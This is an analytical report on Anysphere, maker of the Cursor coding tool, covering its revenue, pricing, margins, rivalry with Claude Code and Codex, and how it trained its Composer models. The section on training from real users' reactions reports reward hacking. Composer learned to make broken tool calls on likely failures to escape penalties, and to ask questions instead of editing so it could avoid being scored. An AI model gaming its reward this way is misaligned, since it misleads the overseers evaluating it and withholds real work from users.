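Some sources gave figures below $4 billion in June. The day after the two companies signed the merger agreement, IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put Anysphere's annualized revenue at close to $2.6 billion, and 鲍 gives $2.7 billion. Both describe the figure as revenue for the whole company, but Bloomberg had already reported $3 billion on 21 May.

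The lower figures are probably a couple of months old. According to 鲍, the $2.7 billion was about 14 times the figure of a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about $193 million, close to Asplund's $200 million for April 2025. Anysphere was already above $500 million by June 2025, so a June-to-June comparison would have shown only a fivefold rise. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month between February and May 2026, it would have passed $2.6 billion in April.

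The $2.6 billion might instead cover only sales to businesses. That would be 65% of $4 billion, which is believable given how fast those sales were growing, but IDC doesn't describe the figure that way.

On either explanation, $4 billion is the better figure for the whole company in June. Three sources report it, but they may not be independent. Oninvest attributes it to an unnamed person who spoke to Forbes, and the other two may have taken it from the same place. The figure also implies that revenue grew by a third in less than four weeks after Bloomberg reported $3 billion, although it had been growing by about 15% a month. More likely, Anysphere had reached $3 billion some time before Bloomberg's report.

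### Doubling times

Anysphere's annualized revenue grew tenfold from January to November 2025, from $100 million to $1 billion. On average, it doubled about every three months.

Annualized revenue tripled from $1 billion in November 2025 to $3 billion in May 2026, which is 1.6 doublings in six months, or one every 3.8 months. Using June's $4 billion figure instead gives two doublings in seven months, or one every 3.5 months. Percentage growth was therefore slightly slower than in the first period, but the amount of annualized revenue Anysphere added each month rose from about $90 million to more than $300 million.

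Shorter periods give a rougher but more interesting picture.

| Period | Annualized revenue | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April to October 2024 | $4 million to $48 million | 1.7 months |
| January to June 2025 | $100 million to $500 million | 2.2 months |
| June to November 2025 | $500 million to $1 billion | 5 months |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 3 months |
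| February to June 2026 | $2 billion to $4 billion | 4 months |

Growth was slowest in the second half of 2025 and then picked up. The dates are imprecise because Anysphere may have passed $500 million weeks before announcing it. But even if the next doubling, to $1 billion, took only four months, it took nearly twice as long as the one in the spring.

Around then, Anysphere angered subscribers by changing its prices, and Claude Code became a serious competitor. Both could have slowed growth, but the revenue figures don't show how much effect each had.

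Some investors expected annualized revenue to pass $7 billion by the end of 2026, according to 鲍. Reaching that from $4 billion in June would mean doubling every seven or eight months, so even these optimistic investors expected growth to slow.

### What Anysphere took in over a year

The milestones above allow a rough estimate of Anysphere's booked revenue, the amount it actually earned over a given period. The estimate assumes steady percentage growth between milestones and counts a twelfth of the annualized figure as each month's revenue.

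| Quarter | Annualized revenue in its last month | Estimated revenue in the quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2025 | $0.8 billion | $170 million |
| October to December 2025 | $1.2 billion | $260 million |
| January to March 2026 | $2.3 billion | $490 million |
| April to June 2026 | $4.0 billion | $800 million |

The four quarters add up to about $1.7 billion, nearly half of it from the last quarter. That total is 43% of the annualized figure for June. The same method gives about $540 million for calendar year 2025, which ended with annualized revenue at $1.2 billion.

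These estimates would shift if any milestone were wrong, but no plausible path between the milestones puts the year's revenue near $4 billion. Oninvest writes that Anysphere's "annual revenue" exceeded $4 billion shortly before the sale. Taken literally, that figure is more than double what the company had probably earned in a year.

OpenAI's figures show the same gap, and its booked revenue is known. OpenAI had claimed $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 but generated $13.07 billion that year, according to Gizmodo's report on documents obtained by the technology writer Ed Zitron. Growth is enough to explain the gap, though Gizmodo suspects "funky business math". OpenAI's revenue was 3.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. A company growing steadily at that pace would book about 57% of its year-end annualized figure, and OpenAI booked 65%.

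Annualized revenue also assumes that the latest month will repeat. That is fairly safe for subscriptions, since most customers renew, but less so for usage-based charges, which made up a growing part of Anysphere's business. A customer whose programmers run agents heavily in May to finish a project may spend half as much in June, but the annualized figure counts May's bill twelve times. Accounting rules don't define the measure, so each company decides what to include. Annualized revenue also doesn't deduct costs, and Asplund estimates that Anysphere was spending more to serve its customers than they paid.

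### Anysphere in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's results have included Anysphere's revenue since the sale closed on 14 August 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, but gives no separate figure for Anysphere. The segment also includes Grok, the social network X and the computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google.

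The purchase accounts for little of the near-tripling in SpaceX's AI revenue, because SpaceX owned Anysphere for only the last 48 days of that quarter. At $4 billion a year, Anysphere would have brought in about $530 million in that time, which is 7% of the segment's revenue and about a tenth of the segment's increase over the previous quarter. Even if Anysphere had grown by half since June, it would have contributed only about $790 million.

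Every revenue figure for Anysphere given here is an unaudited company statement, a press report or an estimate. Audited accounts for Anysphere alone would show how much it earned and lost before the sale, but SpaceX probably did not have to publish any. US securities rules require a listed buyer to file an acquired company's audited accounts only when the purchase is large relative to the buyer. The tests are based on price, assets and income, and the lowest threshold is 20%. By Asplund's figures, the price was about 2% of SpaceX's market value.

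### Subscriptions, then contracts and charges by use

Anysphere's early revenue is about what individual subscriptions would have produced. 鲍 writes that the company reported more than 40,000 customers in 2024. If each paid $20 a month for the Pro plan, they would have brought in $9.6 million a year, between the April 2024 figure of $4 million and the October figure of $48 million. To reach $100 million on Pro subscriptions alone, Anysphere would have needed about 417,000 subscribers. That was a lot for a young company with almost no sales staff, but not impossible, since programmers could download the product and pay by card.

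The same explanation doesn't work for 2026. At $20 a month, $3 billion a year would take 12.5 million subscribers. CNBC reported a little over a million daily users in May 2026. Some paying customers don't open the program every day, but even three million paying customers would have had to spend an average of more than $80 a month each. So the average customer must have been spending several times the price of a Pro subscription.

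Some of that came from more expensive plans and extra products. Oninvest lists an Ultra plan at $200 a month and Bugbot, the automated code reviewer, at $40 a month per user. A change in what the $20 plan covered was probably more important. In mid-2025 Anysphere replaced the plan's allowance of 500 requests a month with one measured in dollars of model use. It apologized to customers who ran up unexpected charges and refunded them, but kept the new system.

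Under the new system, revenue could rise without any new customers. Daily use of the agent typically cost several times the $20 allowance, so as subscribers moved from code completion to agents, many bought a bigger plan or paid for the excess. Anysphere passed much of this extra money on to the model providers, so revenue from heavy users overstates how much the company kept.

Company-wide contracts came next. Each can add hundreds or thousands of programmers at once, and the engineers who joined from Koala had been preparing Cursor for such customers since mid-2025. Fortune reports that by June 2026, 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Anysphere's tools, which generated 150 million lines of code a day for business customers. 鲍 puts the share at 60%. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a company with ten programmers on Cursor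 may count the same as one with ten thousand.

More usefully, Fortune reported that the enterprise business, meaning sales to large organizations, tripled in the first quarter of 2026. No published figure gives its size at the start of the year, but the company's totals imply an upper limit. Anysphere's annualized revenue rose by about $1.1 billion that quarter, from $1.2 billion to an estimated $2.3 billion. Tripling adds twice the original amount, so if all the growth came from enterprise customers, their annualized revenue rose from about $550 million at the end of December to $1.65 billion at the end of March, or from 46% to 72% of the total.

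If other revenue also grew, the enterprise share was lower at both dates. The share still rose sharply, because enterprise revenue tripled while total revenue only roughly doubled. This rise would also explain why Anysphere's growth picked up in early 2026 after the slower autumn, even though Claude Code was winning over many individual programmers.

### Was Anysphere the fastest-growing software company?

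In 2025, according to Oninvest, Bloomberg called Anysphere the fastest-growing startup in history because its revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million in twelve months. Later claims are narrower. Asplund calls it the fastest-growing subscription software company in history, and Fortune says it was "by some measures" the fastest-growing company selling software to businesses.

How long Anysphere took to reach $1 billion depends on the starting date. Fortune writes that it took under 24 months. Anysphere reached $1 billion in November 2025, so Fortune's count starts no earlier than the end of 2023, when annualized revenue was around $1 million. It took 32 months from Cursor's launch in March 2023 and almost four years from the company's founding. Comparisons of startups commonly start at $1 million, but that leaves out the months spent finding a product that people would pay for.

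Asplund's figures for rival coding tools can be compared with Cursor's at similar dates. The Cursor column gives the nearest milestone, or a range where the date falls between two milestones.

| Rival | Date | Rival's annualized revenue | Cursor's at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | November 2024 | $400 million | $65 million |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | $82 million | Over $500 million |
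| OpenAI's Codex | January 2026 | $1 billion | $1.2 billion to $2 billion |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | February 2026 | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Cognition, maker of Devin | April 2026 | $492 million | About $2.6 billion |

Cursor easily outgrew the other startups, and it overtook Copilot despite a later start and a much smaller parent company. Claude Code grew even faster. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and it reached $2.5 billion in a year, while Cursor took nearly three years from its launch to reach $2 billion. Codex, which OpenAI launched after Claude Code, reached $1 billion in less than a year.

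A ranking of startups can fairly leave out Claude Code and Codex, because they are products rather than companies and their makers already had models, customers and large sales teams. That reasoning doesn't exclude Anthropic itself, which was founded only a year before Anysphere, sells mostly to businesses and released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, the month Cursor launched. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for a single quarter, ten times what Anysphere probably earned in the year before its sale.

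Anysphere's claim to fast growth is strongest for the period when its revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million with a small team and hardly any marketing. By the time SpaceX bought it, at least one company of about the same age, which was also one of Anysphere's main suppliers, had grown far faster.

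## Why did relying on other companies' models become a problem?

Most of Anysphere's early customers paid a flat monthly fee, while Anysphere paid its model providers by the token. Once subscribers moved from code completion and chat to agents, the heaviest users cost Anysphere far more than they paid. Then Anthropic and OpenAI began selling their own coding agents at prices that were hard for Anysphere to match while it was buying their models.

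### A flat fee and a metered bill

Serving one more customer costs an ordinary software company very little. It typically keeps 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of providing the service. This share, called the gross margin, has to cover research, marketing and most salaries.

Anysphere's main direct cost was model use. Until June 2025, its $20 Pro plan allowed 500 requests a month to outside models, and a request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet counted as two. Requests counted the same regardless of size, so renaming a variable used as much of the allowance as an agent task that read thirty files and ran the tests ten times.

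The earlier login form example used invented token counts of ten rounds of 20,000 input tokens each and 10,000 output tokens in all. In June 2025, Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. At those prices, the input would cost 25 cents and the output 10 cents.

| | All input at full price | Three quarters of input discounted |
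| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one agent task | 35 cents | 18 cents |
| Tasks that cost $20 | 57 | 110 |
| Cost of 500 tasks | $175 | $91 |

Both columns assume that Anysphere paid the list price and counted each task as one request. The second column also assumes that Google charged a tenth of the normal price for stored input.

At full price, a subscriber who gave the agent three such tasks every working day would cost Anysphere about $22 a month and use only an eighth of the allowance. With the discount, the monthly cost would pass $20 at a little over five tasks a day. Neither workload is unusual for a professional programmer.

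A company that charges a flat fee can cover some heavy users if it has enough light ones. If a light user costs Anysphere $5 a month, the company has $15 left over, so it needs about ten light users to cover one who runs 500 tasks at full price. Agents made this harder because they raised the cost of each request and gave people a reason to make more requests.

GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. In April 2026 it paused sign-ups for paid plans, and one of its executives said it was now common for a few requests to cost more than the plan's price, according to Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch*.

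### The pricing change of June and July 2025

On 16 June 2025 Anysphere began limiting Pro subscribers by the cost of the models they used instead of the number of requests they made. Subscribers got at least $20 of model use a month at the providers' API prices. They also got unlimited use of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and Anysphere removed its cap on the number of actions an agent could take per request. The same day it launched Ultra, a $200 plan with 20 times as much use as Pro. Plans for teams did not change.

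Many subscribers did not understand what they had been moved to. Anysphere revised the announcement and the pricing page on 30 June, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures*. It took responsibility for the confusion in Cursor's forum post *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, but most of the replies were further questions. People wanted to know what "$20 of inference" meant, how much they had left and why they couldn't see it on screen.

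The most damaging word was "unlimited", which applied only to Auto, though many subscribers thought it covered every model. One wrote on Cursor's forum that they had believed this and kept telling the AI to "try harder" whenever its code failed, then found out about the limit when the $20 was nearly gone. Another reported $40 to $60 in extra charges. *Pro Plan Rate Limit Transparency Issues* called it false advertising. Several people were angry that the terms had changed midway through a billing period they had already paid for.

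Anysphere apologized on 4 July. "We recognize that we didn't handle this pricing rollout well and we're sorry," Truell wrote in a blog post quoted in *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn't warn you about* (Gülen, 2025). The company kept the new pricing system but offered full refunds to customers who emailed about unexpected charges incurred from 16 June to 4 July.

For a typical user, the cut was smaller than the complaints suggest. Anysphere said that $20 covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, 550 to Gemini or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The old plan had allowed 500 requests, but each Sonnet request counted as two, so someone who used only Sonnet for ordinary tasks went from 250 requests to about 225, a loss of about a tenth. At the new price of nearly 9 cents per request, 250 Sonnet requests cost more than $22. Unless Anysphere had a discount, it had therefore been losing money on even a typical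 subscriber who spent the whole allowance on Sonnet.

Subscribers who gave the agent long tasks lost much more. Anysphere, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Cursor*, explained that newer models could use more tokens on long tasks, and that the hardest requests cost ten times as much as simple ones. Willison, a software developer, guessed that the company had been losing money on skilled users who packed a lot of work into each request. One forum user on the $20 plan saw a banner congratulating them on saving $200 in a month, which supports his guess.

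In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, Zitron blames Anthropic instead. On 30 May, about two weeks before the change, Anthropic introduced a priority service for customers who committed in advance to a certain volume of tokens. Those who didn't commit risked slower responses at busy times. Zitron argues that these commitments, together with Anthropic's charges for storing input, raised Anysphere's costs. He reports that Anysphere's Amazon cloud bill doubled from $6.2 million in May to $12.6 million in June.

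The Amazon bill is weak evidence that a change in Anthropic's terms raised Anysphere's costs, although the timing fits. The bill covers everything Anysphere bought from Amazon, and Zitron says most of Anysphere's computing came from Anthropic. Anysphere was also growing fast, and Anthropic had released two new models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on 22 May. Heavier use of agents could have doubled the bill without any change in Anthropic's terms.

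The new system limited Anysphere's losses on Pro subscribers by charging them for excess usage. It also let them see what the models cost. One forum user asked what advantage Cursor had over buying from the provider and using Claude Code, if subscribers were paying API prices anyway.

The more expensive plans still included more model use than customers paid for. By mid-2026, Ultra cost $200 and included $400 of model use, while Pro+, a middle plan, cost $60 and included $70, according to Amplifying, a site that compares coding tools. At list prices, an Ultra customer who used the whole allowance would have cost Anysphere twice what the customer paid. The company must have been counting on discounts, customers who didn't use everything, or both.

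### What is known of the gross margin

Anysphere never published its gross margin. The best figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which put it at minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning that Anysphere spent $123 serving customers for every $100 they paid. Dotan's *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (2025) and the commentator ethanding's *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* provide earlier evidence from unnamed people. The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) and Sacra's *Cursor* provide evidence for April 2026.

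| Date | Gross margin | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least the first year of reselling models | Slightly positive | ethanding |
| August 2025 | Negative, varying from week to week | Dotan |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Minus 23% | The Information |
| April 2026 | Slightly positive | The Information; The Next Web; Sacra |
| June 2026 | About minus 20% | Asplund |

The last row is probably out of date. Asplund works for Sacra, whose own profile of the company shows the margin turning positive by April. The minus 20% looks like the January figure, rounded.

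Profitability varied widely between customers. Dotan called a minority of individual developers "the biggest sinkhole", and in April 2026 individual accounts were still losing money while large companies' accounts were making it. Companies paid for each programmer and for usage, so their heavy users brought in more revenue. Companies accounted for about 60% of Anysphere's revenue by then. The April improvement came partly from the shift toward companies, and partly from cheaper outside models and Anysphere's own model, Composer.

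Even a gross margin of minus 23% may make the business look better than it is. Some AI startups record part of their model costs as marketing, which improves the gross margin without changing the overall loss, and The Information gives Cursor as an example.

Anysphere lost nearly $900 million overall in its last fiscal year, according to Contrary Research. If that year also ended in January 2026, revenue was probably around $650 million. A gross margin of minus 23% for the whole year would then account for about $150 million of the loss. The other $750 million must have gone to things like research, training models, staff and whatever model costs Anysphere counted as marketing.

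That is hard to reconcile with Dotan's August 2025 report that the company was spending only single-digit millions a month more than it took in and had about $1 billion in the bank. Either spending rose enormously in the autumn, or much of the loss came from non-cash expenses, such as shares given to employees.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released a test version of Claude Code in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May. It runs in the terminal, a window where programmers type commands, and needs no editor. OpenAI followed with Codex, an agent that works on OpenAI's servers and can be reached through ChatGPT.

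Cursor had an agent too, but its founders had built an editor because they believed programmers would stay in control. As models got better at finishing tasks alone, programmers needed to spend less time in an editor, so having the best one mattered less.

Asplund writes that the turning point came in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and that Anysphere responded by declaring a state of emergency and prioritizing its own models. Anysphere had already changed Cursor to run up to eight agents at once. Cursor 3.0 later replaced the usual editor layout with a screen for managing agents. Anysphere says that agents working unattended on cloud servers produced more than 30% of the changes it merged into its own code.

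In July 2025 Claude Code was bringing in nearly $400 million a year, somewhat less than Cursor. Anthropic said that by February 2026 the figure had passed $2.5 billion, more than double what it was at the start of the year. Claude Code must therefore have begun 2026 below $1.25 billion, roughly level with Cursor's $1.2 billion. Asplund says Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025. If so, its lead was very small until it widened in the first weeks of 2026.

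Business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled in those same weeks, and businesses came to provide more than half of Claude Code's revenue. Anysphere was finally making money on the same kind of customer.

In April, the blogger Kevin (2026) wrote in *Cursor and SpaceX* that Codex had also overtaken Cursor, but gave no figure. Asplund estimated that Codex was at only $1 billion in January, so it would have had to grow very quickly to pass Cursor on revenue.

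The rivalry also complicated fundraising. Contrary Research reports that some late-stage investors, including Iconiq, had just invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and did not want to back a competitor at a $50 billion valuation. But Accel and Coatue, which led Anysphere's Series D, also invested in Anthropic's February 2026 round.

### Why a provider can charge less

When Anysphere resold Claude, the price it paid already included Anthropic's profit. Anthropic itself had to cover only the cost of running the model.

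The size of that advantage depends on Anthropic's gross margin. In December 2025, Anthropic expected a 40% margin for the year, according to Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, so a dollar of sales cost it about 60 cents to provide. Suppose a developer on a $200 monthly plan uses $400 of Claude in a month at list prices. Without a discount, Anysphere would pay $400 and lose $200. Anthropic would spend about $240 to serve the same developer on its own $200 plan and lose about $40. To break even, Anysphere would have to charge this developer $400, about two thirds more than Anthropic would.

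Ethanding claims a much bigger gap, with Claude Code's users paying about a fifth as much per token as Anysphere did. Anthropic would need a gross margin of 80% on its API sales, twice its expected average, to offer that discount without losing money. If the claim is right, Anthropic was probably selling Claude Code to many subscribers below cost.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* describes an internal Anysphere analysis, first reported by Forbes, which found that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. Someone who had seen other analyses put the figure at $5,000 by early 2026. Both figures are maximums, and most subscribers would use much less. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models, and Anysphere was not a neutral judge of a competitor's prices.

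Anthropic had reasons to accept thin margins or losses on Claude Code. A developer who used Claude through Cursor could switch to GPT or Gemini from a menu, and Anthropic would lose the income without ever having dealt with the customer. Claude Code gave Anthropic a direct relationship with developers. It also let Anthropic train its models on the harness they would run in, which Kevin considers essential to making the best coding agents.

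Even providers limit their subsidies, though. Anthropic added weekly caps to its Claude subscriptions in August 2025 because some people were using thousands of dollars of computing on a $200 plan.

Still, a price gap was dangerous for Anysphere because few people pay for two of these tools. Both companies charged $200 a month for their heavy-use plans. Willison expected that most professional programmers could justify only one such subscription, and that once they had picked one, they would be less likely to try the other.

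Business customers made the same comparison when their contracts came up for renewal in 2026. The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness*, drawing on The Information, describes a consulting firm that had paid Anysphere about $200,000 a year for 800 licences, or $21 a month each. Anysphere asked for $1.5 million for the same use, or $156 a month each. The firm bargained it down to $250,000, or $26 a month each.

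If the first offer was close to what the models cost, Anysphere accepted a large loss to keep the customer. The drugmaker Sanofi also faced a price about five times higher. Its chief digital officer said he might not renew: "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

### Windsurf loses Claude

A supplier can also simply stop selling. In June 2025 that happened to Windsurf, a smaller rival of Cursor that also depended on Claude.

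Reports appeared that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within days, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all of its direct supply of three Claude models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says the company had less than a week's notice. Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough for all its users. Users on the free plan could access the models only through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf cut its price for Gemini to encourage people to use it.

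Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for everything it used. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI was the main reason Anthropic cut its access to Claude. He told a conference that it would be "odd" to supply Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

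Later events suggest that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than capacity. The sale to OpenAI fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company. On 16 July, Windsurf announced that all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out that Anthropic had a second motive, since Windsurf competed with Claude Code, and that a provider could also harm a rival less visibly by slowing its service. They use the case to argue for a law requiring providers to treat similar customers, including their own products, alike on price, speed and quality. The rule resembles net neutrality, which would stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others.

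In January 2026, Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic. The next month, xAI became part of SpaceX.

Anysphere kept its access to Anthropic's models throughout. It was Anthropic's largest customer, according to Zitron, so cutting it off would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. Windsurf had competed with Claude Code for months before it lost access over a reported sale to a rival AI company. While Anysphere stayed independent, Anthropic was therefore more likely to raise its prices or offer Claude Code's users a better deal than to cut it off. The risk of a cut-off would grow if Anysphere sold itself to another model developer, and in August 2026 OpenAI did give notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor.

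### What customers still came to Cursor for

Cursor kept growing despite this. Its annualized revenue reached $2.7 billion in March 2026, according to The Information, and $4 billion in May, by Sacra's estimate. By April it had more than a million paying customers, including about 50,000 business teams. Kevin wrote that it was rare for a company to be doing so well while everyone wondered whether it was "the walking dead".

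Cursor appealed to customers partly because it offered Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in one program, while Claude Code was designed for Anthropic's models. Customers could use an expensive model for a difficult bug and a cheap one for routine edits, without learning a new tool or signing another contract. They could also try better models as soon as they came out. Cursor offered GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Truell praised the model on OpenAI's launch broadcast.

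The choice also helped Anysphere. Dotan thought GPT-5 might be a "liferaft", since every customer who switched to it reduced the company's bill from Anthropic. Anysphere later added a router that automatically sends simple tasks to cheaper models. This may also have helped customers' budgets. In data from a firm called Weave, Cursor bills rose less than Claude Code bills over six months in 2026, despite the renewal shocks.

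Some customers stayed for the editor. One of the angriest subscribers on the forum in July 2025 had chosen Cursor over Claude Code because they liked working in VS Code and disliked letting a command-line agent run for a long time.

But a choice of models gives a reseller bargaining power only if its customers will accept a substitute. Another subscriber complained that the allowance of 550 Gemini requests was irrelevant because most people used Claude Sonnet. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Dotan's report of huge Anthropic bills. As long as customers insisted on Claude for difficult work, Anysphere had to buy it.

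A cheaper model would help only if programmers would use it. By early 2026, Anysphere's own Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model in Cursor, and running it cost the company much less than paying for Anthropic's large models.

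## How did Anysphere build its own models, and why did it need more compute?

Anysphere's first models completed code and were small enough to run on every keystroke. In October 2025 it released Composer, the first of a line of larger models for its coding agent. It made at least two of them, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By spring 2026 Anysphere wanted to train a much larger model from scratch but lacked the compute.

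### A model that learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor's completion model handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Jackson had joined Anysphere when it bought Supermaven.

The code often doesn't show what the programmer will do next, and in those cases it is better to suggest nothing. Copilot used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and dropped those that scored below 15%. Anysphere instead trained the completion model itself not to make suggestions in such cases.

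Anysphere used reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Here the scores were based on how users responded to suggestions. In a simplified version that Jackson and his co-authors give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion, the expected score for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. Anysphere's real scoring also accounted for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

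This feedback goes out of date quickly because each update changes the model that made the suggestions. Anysphere therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. So users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected far fewer. If they had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the number they rejected would have fallen from 70 to 49.

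### The first Composer

An agent needs a more capable model than completion does, but Anysphere thought speed still mattered. It tested a fast prototype, codenamed Cheetah, then released Composer on 29 October 2025.

Cursor's *Composer* describes how the company trained its Composer model by giving it software tasks in large codebases and the same search, editing and command tools that the agent has in Cursor. Reinforcement learning favoured attempts that used these tools efficiently and ran several at once. The model also developed useful habits without specific training, such as writing and running tests. Training took thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes, isolated computers in the cloud where a model can run code safely.

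Anysphere said Composer generated text four times as fast as models of similar ability, but acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both outperformed it at coding.

Outsiders had little information with which to judge the model. Anysphere took the scores from a private benchmark, sorted rival models into classes, and showed only the best in each. One reader of leerob's *Composer* (2025), a forum thread about the release, complained that the company had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or adapted an existing one. Willison found no way to call the model from outside Cursor, which made independent testing harder.

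Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026, with more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning.

### How Anysphere trained Composer 2

Composer 2 came out on 19 March 2026. Anysphere published far more about it, mainly in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), whose contributors include Truell, Sanger and Asif.

Its starting point, Kimi K2.5, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it is divided into many sections and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run it. Anysphere then trained Kimi further in two phases.

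The first phase was more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Moonshot had already done this with Kimi, and Anysphere continued it with mostly code. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said this phase taught the model about code libraries and common patterns. It did not teach the model to tell correct code from incorrect code.

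Anysphere used a smaller model to test whether the extra pretraining was worth the expense. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

The second phase was reinforcement learning on coding tasks:

1. Anysphere's system picks a task, such as a bug report with a copy of the codebase.
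2. The model attempts it several times in separate sandboxes. Each attempt is a whole agent session, perhaps 50 rounds of reading, editing and running commands.
3. The system scores each attempt, mainly on whether the code is correct.
4. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new tasks.

Suppose the model attempts the login form 16 times and four attempts work. If a working form scores 1 and a broken one 0, the average is 0.25. The four successes count as +0.75 each and the twelve failures as −0.25 each. If all 16 attempts work, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so Anysphere had to keep finding harder tasks.

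Smaller rewards and penalties covered the model's style and behavior. For example, the model lost points for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also lost points for long sessions, but the penalty for each extra step shrank as the session went on, because a programmer notices a wasted step more in a quick fix than in a job of several hundred steps.

Long jobs raised another problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about 200,000 tokens for Composer 2. When Composer 2 nears that limit, it writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. Anysphere included these summaries in training, so a summary that left out something important lowered the attempt's score. According to VentureBeat, Anysphere reported that this method produced half as many errors from lost information as carefully written summarizing instructions did, and used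 a fifth of the tokens.

### Training on real users' reactions

Anysphere also extended the completion model's method to Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens of live sessions, turning users' reactions into scores and updating the model. If the new version passed its tests, Anysphere could release it about five hours after the cycle began.

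| Measure, Composer 1.5 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. The investment firm Accel had predicted that usage data would reinforce Cursor's lead, and this was the most direct use of such data that Anysphere described. Cassano explained that live feedback can only improve a model that is already good, because users won't keep using a bad one.

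Scoring by user reaction also created loopholes. At first Anysphere threw out any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Anysphere noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

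### Composer 2's results and price

The technical report gives these scores, as percentages, for March 2026. Newer models have since replaced all the rivals in the table.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
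| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

Anysphere ran most of these tests itself, though the Opus score on Terminal-Bench comes from that benchmark's public leaderboard. Rival developers generally reported higher scores for their own models. On Terminal-Bench, they reported 65.4 for Opus and 75.1 for GPT-5.4, which would put Composer 2 behind both.

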